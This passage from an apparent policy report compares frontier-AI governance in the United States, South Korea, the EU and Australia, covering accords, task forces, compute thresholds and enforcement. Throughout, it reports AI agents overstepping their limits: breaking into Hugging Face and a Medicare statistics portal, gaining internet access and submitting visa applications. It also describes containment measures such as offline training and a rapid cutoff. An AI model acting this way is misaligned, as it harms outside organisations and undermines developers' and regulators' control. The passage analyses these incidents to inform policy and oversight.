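The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. There is therefore no procedure for deciding whether a company has broken the accord, and a company that breaks it faces no fine or loss of permission to sell its model. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

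The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act against businesses that deceive consumers, which might include a developer that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned. But the FTC could not use that power against a company that openly abandoned the accord, or one that carried out a weak audit and described it accurately.

The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Newsweek, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), objected that morality was an odd basis for regulating such a dangerous technology, and perhaps the last quality anyone would associate with corporate boardrooms.

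### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

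The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its remit is to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting the interests of Americans, which leaves its leaders to decide what to do when the two conflict. The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), but its leaders have legal powers in their own jobs, and Ferguson's could matter most to the companies.

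Trump said the Force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, a wider group than the six companies that signed the accord. But officials choose whom to invite, whereas in 2025 anyone could send a comment. Nobody has to publish what those invited say or explain why the Force ignored it.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, as first reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The meeting began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, so the Force's conclusions are due in mid-February 2027. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the members asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other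 dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules.

The third subject, model control, goes beyond the June order, which dealt with people who attack computers. A report on it would have to cover AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. The Force's first case involved such a system, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

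Its leaders have also warned AI companies that they will not tolerate late reports of incidents or inadequate efforts to fix them. Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, are running a working group on the accord.

Whether companies will use Michael's system depends on how the government treats those that report. The Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Limiting liability makes sense if the main problem is that lawyers advise companies not to report. The government may learn more by forgoing fines if companies then report more incidents.

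A company could work carelessly and then report an incident to gain protection. Agencies could reduce this risk by limiting the relief to companies that report within a fixed time and then repair the fault. Without a legal duty to report, however, a company can still stay silent if it expects nobody to discover an incident.

According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may go further and let industry leaders set up their own organisation to write safety and security standards. He knows this model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. American stockbrokers police themselves through an industry body that can fine or expel members. This works because the law requires most brokers to belong to the body and the SEC supervises it. A voluntary AI body with no regulator supervising it would have little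 power over a developer that preferred to leave.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has a more specific proposal, which is for Washington to require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This information would help officials judge how close the companies are to AI that improves itself without people, the danger that AISI's directors wrote to the British prime minister about. Companies could supply it without delaying any releases, so the proposal is hard to oppose on grounds of speed. Developers would probably object that it exposes trade secrets, which is a reason to keep the disclosures confidential.

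### The case for letting companies police themselves

The administration argues that companies understand their models better than officials do and can change a safeguard in days, while Congress may take years to pass a law. It also argues that if a law delays American companies and Chinese ones carry on, equally dangerous models could come from a country over which Washington has much less influence.

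The argument about speed is strong against detailed technical rules. A statute that specified particular tests in 2024 would be out of date by now. The argument is weaker against a duty to report incidents or to let an independent body examine a model, because such duties do not depend on current technology.

The argument about China depends partly on how far ahead American companies are. On AISI's cyber tests, two Chinese open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models. The 90-day review in the abandoned draft would equal roughly two-fifths to three-quarters of that lead, while a 30-day review equals a seventh to a quarter. On these figures, Trump's objection to the longer period had some basis.

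But a review before release delays only the release. The company can keep training its next model during those weeks, and the government can use the reviewed model for its own defence. The delay would shrink the country's technical lead only if it reduced the company's income or customer feedback enough to slow its research. A requirement to stop training would be much more disruptive, though OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026 without being required to.

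### OpenAI stops training

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries many actions and is rewarded for the successful ones. The pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Axios reported the pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

In the second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes the company made. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment. A central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also review a model before it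 moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

These pauses are the best evidence for the administration's view. OpenAI gave up valuable training time though no law required it to, and it made changes that a regulator might have taken months to draft. Basu reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

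They also support the critics, because both pauses came after something had gone wrong. The second began less than three weeks after the first was due to end. On the day of the White House ceremony, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, employees saw the danger in time, but the company's own procedures did not ensure that it acted on their warnings.

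The accord's second layer might have helped, since a team responsible for checking controls is harder to ignore than a worried engineer. A board committee that received the warnings could have asked why nobody had acted. But OpenAI could have set up the same team and committee without an accord, and if the executives had overruled them, nobody outside the company would have had a right to know.

The decision to resume was also OpenAI's alone. Brockman signed the accord while the second pause was still in force, and the company restarted training two days later. The new safeguards may well have justified that, but no public body had to agree that they did, and no other developer had to stop. A company that pauses alone delays its own work while its competitors can catch up, which gives even a conscientious company a reason to keep its pauses short. A rule binding all American developers would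 remove much of that disadvantage among them, but not against Chinese companies.

The sums involved increase the temptation. In the leaked prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An executive in that position might want to be careful and still find it very difficult to delay a model that the share price depends on.

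OpenAI's record therefore supports the view that self-regulating companies can respond quickly once they recognise a problem, but it gives much less reason to trust them to recognise it in time. The government could improve on this without a detailed rulebook. It could require companies to report serious incidents, protect employees who raise concerns, and give an outside body access to the evidence before training resumes.

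### State laws and the fight over preemption

Some American developers already have legal duties under state law, although Congress has not legislated. California's law on frontier AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As enacted, it requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York passed a similar law in December 2025.

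These laws are modest, and a $1 million fine means little to a company worth a trillion dollars. But unlike the White House accord, California's law provides for a public document that outsiders can use to check a company's conduct, a deadline for reporting and a penalty. It also covers most of the leading American developers, because they have their headquarters or many of their customers in the state.

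The technology industry and its investors want Congress to override state AI laws with federal law, a power called preemption. They argue that fifty different sets of rules would hold back innovation. According to the Daily Herald, the Silicon Valley investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz launched a $100 million political fund in 2025 to oppose candidates who support AI laws they consider burdensome. The newspaper also reports that many of the companies trying to limit state laws had donated to Trump's inauguration or his White House ballroom.

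Congress has so far resisted blocking state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump instead ordered the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days to challenge state laws in court (TokenRing (2025)). An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a particular law is unconstitutional or conflicts with a federal one. The second argument is difficult to make because there is no federal statute on frontier AI.

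The industry's objection to fifty sets of state rules is fair, particularly when applied to small companies. It is weaker for frontier AI, because a few very rich developers build the models and the main state laws are similar. A single federal standard that kept the duties to report and disclose would be simpler for everyone. If Congress abolished the state laws and relied on the voluntary accord, the companies would no longer face any binding rules of this kind in the United States.

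### Where Congress stands

Members of Congress have proposed measures ranging from mandatory testing to a complete ban. The Congressional Research Service lists a House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would create frameworks for transparency and security testing of frontier models. Newsweek reported in September that competition with China was producing an unusually broad consensus on AI legislation, although members may still disagree about what to require of American companies.

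Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that greatly exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the definitions would cover existing systems. If so, the bill would be very hard to pass, because businesses and federal agencies already rely on those systems.

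Casar has since proposed a narrower aim for the next Congress, a ban on AI that builds better AI. It would target the process that most worries AISI's directors and would not restrict ordinary products. Legislators would still have to distinguish banned systems from the coding agents that every leading developer already uses in its research. Officials could not enforce that distinction without knowing what happens inside the companies, so the disclosures that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would have to come first.

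## South Korea and the European Union: binding laws with compute thresholds

South Korea and the European Union have passed general laws on AI with special duties for the largest models. Both laws identify these models with a compute threshold, based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single additions and multiplications, used in training. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in South Korea. The US Congress has not passed a comparable law, Britain has no law on frontier AI, and Australia proposed mandatory guardrails but dropped them.

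### How South Korea made its law

South Korea's National Assembly approved the AI Basic Act in December 2024, the same month it impeached the president. The ruling and opposition parties still agreed on AI, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). The law took effect on 22 January 2026, and South Korea became the second jurisdiction, after the EU, with a comprehensive AI law.

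The Assembly left many details, including the compute threshold, to a decree that the government could write itself. The Ministry of Science and ICT invited comments on its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* from 12 November to 22 December 2025. This six-week period was about three times as long as the one China allowed for comments on its emergency guide. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that people wrote mainly about definitions, transparency, safety duties and high-impact systems. Two days after the deadline, the ministry announced that it would keep the decree largely as drafted.

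Two days gave officials very little time to weigh late submissions, although they could have read the earlier ones as they arrived. The ministry says it consulted stakeholders extensively before it published the draft, so companies and specialists probably had most of their influence before the wider public saw it.

The ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties, but it gave companies a grace period of at least a year. The period covers fact-finding investigations as well as fines (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*). Official documents describe the intended result as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", as quoted in a critical analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A year without routine investigations is a real concession to industry. The same analysis also criticizes the government for renaming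 the law's central oversight body, the National AI Committee, as the National AI Strategy Committee, though a new name proves little.

### High-impact uses and very large models

The AI Basic Act classifies a system as high-impact based on what people use it for. The listed areas include health care, energy, drinking water, hiring and loans, where a mistake can affect someone's life, safety or basic rights. A small model that screens loan applications can therefore be high-impact even though a far more capable chatbot may not be. The company responsible for a high-impact system must manage the risks, protect users, explain the system's results as far as it can and have a person oversee it.

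The duties for very large models apply regardless of how the models are used. A developer must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* gives the threshold as 10^26 FLOP, the same as in California's law. The decree also takes account of how advanced a model is and how serious its risks are. When the law took effect, officials acknowledged that no model in the world yet met all the criteria. The frontier rules therefore applied to no models at first, but they gave the ministry a framework for later ones.

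The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. A company can be fined for failing to appoint a representative in South Korea, failing to give a required notification, refusing an inspection or ignoring a corrective order. A developer that skipped its risk assessment would apparently be fined only if it also ignored an order to carry one out.

A suspended service would cost a leading AI company much more than the fine. AlgeriaTech reports that the ministry can order a suspension when it considers a system a safety threat, even during the grace period. But officials would have trouble justifying such an order without an investigation, and Chambers, a legal publisher, expects investigations during this period only in exceptional circumstances.

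The duty to appoint a representative applies to foreign developers. OpenAI and Google are among those that must name one, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. Officials can then send orders to someone in the country, even if the engineers and computers are in the United States.

South Korea also has an AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded electronics research institute. The AI Basic Act gives it a legal basis, which Britain's AISI lacks. The law firm Cooley (2026) lists evaluation among the South Korean institute's tasks, but there is little public evidence of how much access it gets to unreleased models.

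### The EU's rules for systemic risk

The EU took longer than South Korea. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The member states and the European Parliament added them during the negotiations, and the Act became law in 2024. The rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, more than five years after its proposal.

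All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The stricter duties concern systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

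Developers of AI models with systemic risk must evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Open-source models with systemic risk are not exempt. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

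The Commission presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, sets out what happens next:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it.
2. It can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the stricter duties apply.
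3. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.
4. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

The Commission does not appear to have published this list or said how many models developers have notified it about, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer has failed to notify it about a model.

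### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,000 participants contributed, including developers, smaller companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical measures against systemic risk. The Commission also invited developers to separate workshops with the lead experts.

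This was a much wider group than the 22 organisations behind China's draft guide to using AI safely. But taking part required time and technical knowledge, which favoured companies with staff for such work. The participants also did not represent the European public.

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Signing is voluntary. CFG notes that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic signed. Meta refused that summer, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

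### Three invented models

A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training starts. The usual rule is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust it, which gives the 6.

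Model B in the table has 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, so its training compute is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Invented model | Parameters | Training tokens | Computation | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above South Korea's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| B | 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
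| C | 2 trillion | 30 trillion | 3.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Model A's developer still has the EU's basic duties, because the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. Model B's developer must notify the Commission and assess systemic risks, but the model would need about four times as much computation to reach South Korea's threshold. If a Korean hospital used Model B to help diagnose patients, South Korea's rules for high-impact uses could still apply.

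The estimate assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token, but many large models use only a fraction of them. If Model C used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its training would take about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, below South Korea's threshold. The estimate can also be too low, because the EU counts computation used to fine-tune a model and generate artificial training data, which the developer has to add.

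### Why lawmakers count computation anyway

A fixed threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computation as the year before to produce the same abilities. A model as capable and as dangerous as Model C would need 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP after one year and 4 × 10^25 after two, which is below South Korea's threshold. After four years it would need about 4.4 × 10^24, which is also below the EU's.

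Neither threshold covers computation that a model uses after release. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so Model A would use 4 × 10^16 FLOP to generate a million tokens of reasoning about one problem, which is one thirty-millionth of its training computation. A user could make it reason a thousand times longer about every problem without changing its legal status.

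A model's risk also depends on its training data. A fairly small model trained on proteins might be more useful for designing a pathogen than a much larger one trained on novels. The European Commission accepts that some models below the threshold could pose systemic risk because of how many people use them or because of scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps.

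Lawmakers still use compute as a measure because developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins. Developers can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists, and even then the results can be misleading.

Cost is another reason to use a compute threshold. In early 2025 the European Commission estimated that training a model at its threshold cost tens of millions of euros, so most universities and start-ups are not subject to the strictest duties. As algorithms and chips improve, however, the same amount of computation gets cheaper and the threshold starts to cover smaller companies.

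A compute threshold is a reasonable way to choose which models officials examine first, but a poor way to decide which ones are dangerous. The EU's law accounts for this limit better than South Korea's because the Commission can add a model that the threshold misses and exempt one that it wrongly includes. A bill in South Korea's National Assembly would also let the state designate high-risk models.

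### The EU's first cases

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to correct problems. A company that refuses it information or access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million, tens of thousands of times South Korea's maximum.

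The House of Commons committee found that Britain lacked these powers. A developer can release a model in the EU without the Commission's approval, so the powers do not amount to a licence. The Commission can act after release, and on 11 September 2026 its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

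The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their stricter duties.

The harder cases concern AI agents that broke out of tests. OpenAI had told both the AI Office and the public about its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission is also investigating Anthropic, one of whose models gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed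 over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. The scientific panel of 60 independent experts contributed some of the questions. The AI Office can demand evidence about a company's safeguards, and withholding it could lead to a large fine, but the office cannot stop the company from training a model in California. By early December the Commission had announced no fine or restriction in either case.

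A dispute over what the EU AI Act covers could weaken both cases. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers testing. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future.

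The Commission has a good counterargument, because some duties clearly begin during development. A developer must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will reach the threshold, which can be before training ends. The argument is weaker for a model that the developer never intends to sell. If the developer used such a model only for its own research, the law might not cover it, however dangerous it was.

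Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, and it has to assess the work of companies that employ thousands (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe reported earlier in the year that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

Another weakness, according to Martino Lena (2026) in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'*, is that developers still largely decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these decisions, so that officials could compare companies without telling them what to decide. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which would let officials see more but would need many more experts than the AI Office has.

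### What national authorities still have to do

The member states have little part in supervising frontier models. Their authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, including bans on harmful manipulation and the duty to label deepfakes. By 2 August 2025, each country had to name at least a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. The market surveillance authority checks systems already on sale and serves as the national contact point, while the notifying authority approves the bodies that assess high-risk systems.

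Most member states missed the deadline. By September 2025, only seven of the 27 had a contact point on the Commission's list: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). By March 2026, eight did (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The list probably understates how much work was under way, because a country may have chosen an authority without completing the formalities. But seven months after the deadline, companies and citizens in most of the EU still could not look up whom to contact.

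The delay matters less for high-risk systems than it might have, because the EU has postponed the rules for them. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved those rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. But the labelling rules took effect in August 2026, and a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent followed on 2 December, and a country without a working authority cannot properly enforce either.

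### South Korea starts amending its law

South Korea's first amendments to its AI law took effect on 21 July 2026, six months after the law itself. They direct public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, and they provide support for people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Neither change concerns frontier risk.

Members of the National Assembly have proposed going further. They introduced nine bills between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One, sponsored by Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. The sponsors argue that the present law has no adequate system for such models. Another bill would require companies to limit in advance what an AI agent may do and to manage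 the risks of connecting it to other systems. Legislators were trying to fill gaps in the frontier rules before the ministry had begun to enforce them in earnest.

On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee decided that the government should normally amend existing laws before writing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). It made an exception for defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act does not cover and which will get separate legislation. The EU's AI Act also excludes military and national security uses, so neither law would restrain a government that misused AI in those areas.

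Companies are still unsure what the present law requires. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, complained on 16 November that it was unclear which company had to carry out which duties. According to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), Kang also said that the procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims were inadequate when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident. The grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027. The ministry must either clarify these points by then, extend the period, or start fining companies under rules they say they do not understand.

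## Australia: mandatory guardrails proposed, then dropped

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten legal duties for organisations that develop or use high-risk AI, but it dropped them in December 2025. In November 2026, two months after learning that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website, it promised a different set of duties for frontier AI companies, but these have not become law either.

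### The ten guardrails

The government had already consulted the public once. In 2023 it received over 500 submissions, more than a fifth of them from individuals, and 345 people attended a virtual town hall, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government's interim response*. Officials concluded that voluntary commitments would not prevent harm and that Australia's regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. They published their alternative in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). An organisation that developed or deployed high-risk AI would have had to:

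1. publish who is accountable for its AI and how it will comply with the rules
2. identify risks and reduce them
3. secure its systems and check the quality and origin of its data
4. test a model before release and monitor it afterwards
5. make sure that people can oversee the system and intervene
6. tell users when AI makes decisions about them, talks to them or generates what they see
7. give people a way to challenge the results
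8. share information about the system with other companies in the supply chain
9. keep records that let outsiders check its compliance
10. certify that it complies.

Organisations would have judged for themselves whether a system was high-risk. They would have had to consider possible harm to people's rights, health, safety or legal position, to particular groups, and to the economy, society or environment, as well as how severe and widespread the harm could be. Software that decides which job applicants are suitable would count as high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from timesheets probably would not. Broad principles can cover uses that a fixed list would miss because nobody has thought of them yet, but companies would have had an interest in deciding that their products were low-risk.

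The department wanted the guardrails to apply to all general-purpose models because nobody can foresee all their uses. Developers would have had to attack these models to look for dangerous capabilities. The department did not propose a compute threshold like those in the EU and South Korea, but it asked respondents whether one would work better. A developer could not have escaped the rules by staying just below a threshold, but a start-up with a small language model would have had the same ten duties as OpenAI. Campaigners warned in *Mandatory Guardrails* that one set of rules for every model and company would probably be too strict for some and too lax for others.

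### Three hundred submissions

The department asked for views on three ways to make the guardrails legally binding. Parliament could add them to existing laws one sector at a time, pass a framework law with common definitions and amend other laws to match, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy.

The consultation ran for four weeks, about as long as Canada's later consultation on its AI strategy. The campaigners complained that this was less than half the time allowed in 2023. The department still received over 300 submissions, and the industry minister, Ed Husic, released 256 of them in October 2024. Most treated regulating AI as urgent, according to *Time-Consuming and Costly* (Swan, 2024).

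Respondents disagreed mainly about how to introduce the guardrails. Human rights organisations, media companies and many universities wanted an AI Act, while technology companies such as Atlassian and the four biggest banks opposed one. The Tech Council of Australia, an industry group, argued that a new regulator would be slow and expensive to set up and would concentrate expertise in one place when every agency needed it. In *DISR proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), supported the guardrails but advised against a separate AI regulator. The Australian Academy of Science preferred an AI Act but pointed out that an Act would take the longest to introduce, which the Academy called a substantial risk.

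The government never had to choose between the options.

### Why the government changed its mind

Labor won the May 2025 election, but Husic lost his place in the ministry in a dispute over the balance between party factions, not over AI. Tim Ayres replaced him. Husic had been the guardrails' main sponsor in Cabinet, and the government had not yet drafted a bill when he left.

That August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended in an interim report that the government pause the guardrails until it had reviewed where existing laws fell short. The commission regarded AI-specific rules as a last resort. It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years and wanted to avoid rules that might discourage companies from using AI.

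The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. 9News' *Australia to 'Accelerate' Broad Adoption of AI Under New National Plan* (2025) described the decision not to proceed with mandatory guardrails as a pause, but lawyers read it as more final. According to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, the government confirmed that it would not introduce a standalone AI Act or make the guardrails mandatory.

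The estimate of A$116 billion is a weak argument against the guardrails, because it does not show how much of that gain they would have prevented. In 2024 the department had argued that rules would help growth, since low public trust was making businesses slower to adopt AI. The commission's better argument was that the review of existing law should come first, because if that law already covers most harms, writing ten new duties before the review would duplicate some of it. This justifies completing the review quickly, but it does not justify abandoning the guardrails before the review is done.

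### Would existing law be enough?

In the plan, the government promised to "continue to build on Australia's robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks", as quoted in IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. The law firm Maddocks explains that the government took this approach because most Australian laws are technology-neutral, meaning they prohibit an act such as discrimination or deception whether a person or a computer commits it. The government could fill any gaps with targeted reforms.

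This works fairly well when a biased program rejects a job applicant, since discrimination law already applies to the employer. It works much less well for frontier AI, as an incident six months later showed. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

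Several authorities had powers that might seem relevant:

| Authority | What it can do | The difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy regulator | Investigate the misuse of personal information | The agent apparently obtained none |
| Consumer regulator | Act against misleading claims and unsafe products | OpenAI had not sold the agent to anyone |
| Home Affairs department | Make operators of critical infrastructure protect their systems and report attacks | These duties fall on the operator, not on the developer of the attacking AI |
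| Federal police | Investigate unauthorised access to computers | Prosecutors would normally have to prove intent, and OpenAI said that the breach was unintentional |

The police had the most relevant power, but even in November it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). None of these authorities had a clear power to make OpenAI report the breach or let officials examine the agent. The 2024 guardrails would have helped only in part, because they would have required testing, security and human oversight but included no separate duty to tell the government about an incident.

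OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. The government was responsible for this last part of the delay, which a law that applied only to OpenAI would not have prevented.

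### An institute with A$30 million

The government had announced its AI Safety Institute a week before the National AI Plan. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Australia had committed to creating one, so the institute was overdue when it opened in early 2026. It is part of the industry department, and its first head is Kate Conroy, a philosopher who had led AI work in the air force. Its tasks are to monitor and test advanced AI, share what it learns with regulators, and advise on where the law needs updating, according to Information Age's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*.

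The Australian institute's budget is A$29.9 million over four years, an average of about A$7.5 million a year, with A$3.5 million in the first financial year. AAP's *AI on a budget* puts the British institute's budget at A$120 million a year, about 16 times Australia's average. If each specialist cost A$250,000 a year, Australia's average budget would pay for 30 people and leave nothing for the computing that thorough tests need.

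The Australian institute therefore relies on partners. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science*, it takes part in joint tests with other countries' institutes, including tests of whether AI agents leak data, commit fraud or create cyber threats, and has memorandums of understanding with frontier AI developers. The assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, said in a speech that the institute was already "testing the most powerful models on the planet". Joint testing is a sensible way to use a small budget, but Conroy also plans to study immediate harms to vulnerable Australians, which foreign partners are less likely to study.

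In a January 2026 survey of 139 AI safety professionals by Good Ancestors, an Australian think tank, 77% recommended an operating budget of at least A$25 million a year for the institute, according to Failure First. That minimum was more than three times what the institute received, though people who work in AI safety have an interest in such spending. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* argued for up to A$100 million, out of a federal budget of A$735 billion.

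### What critics and the public wanted

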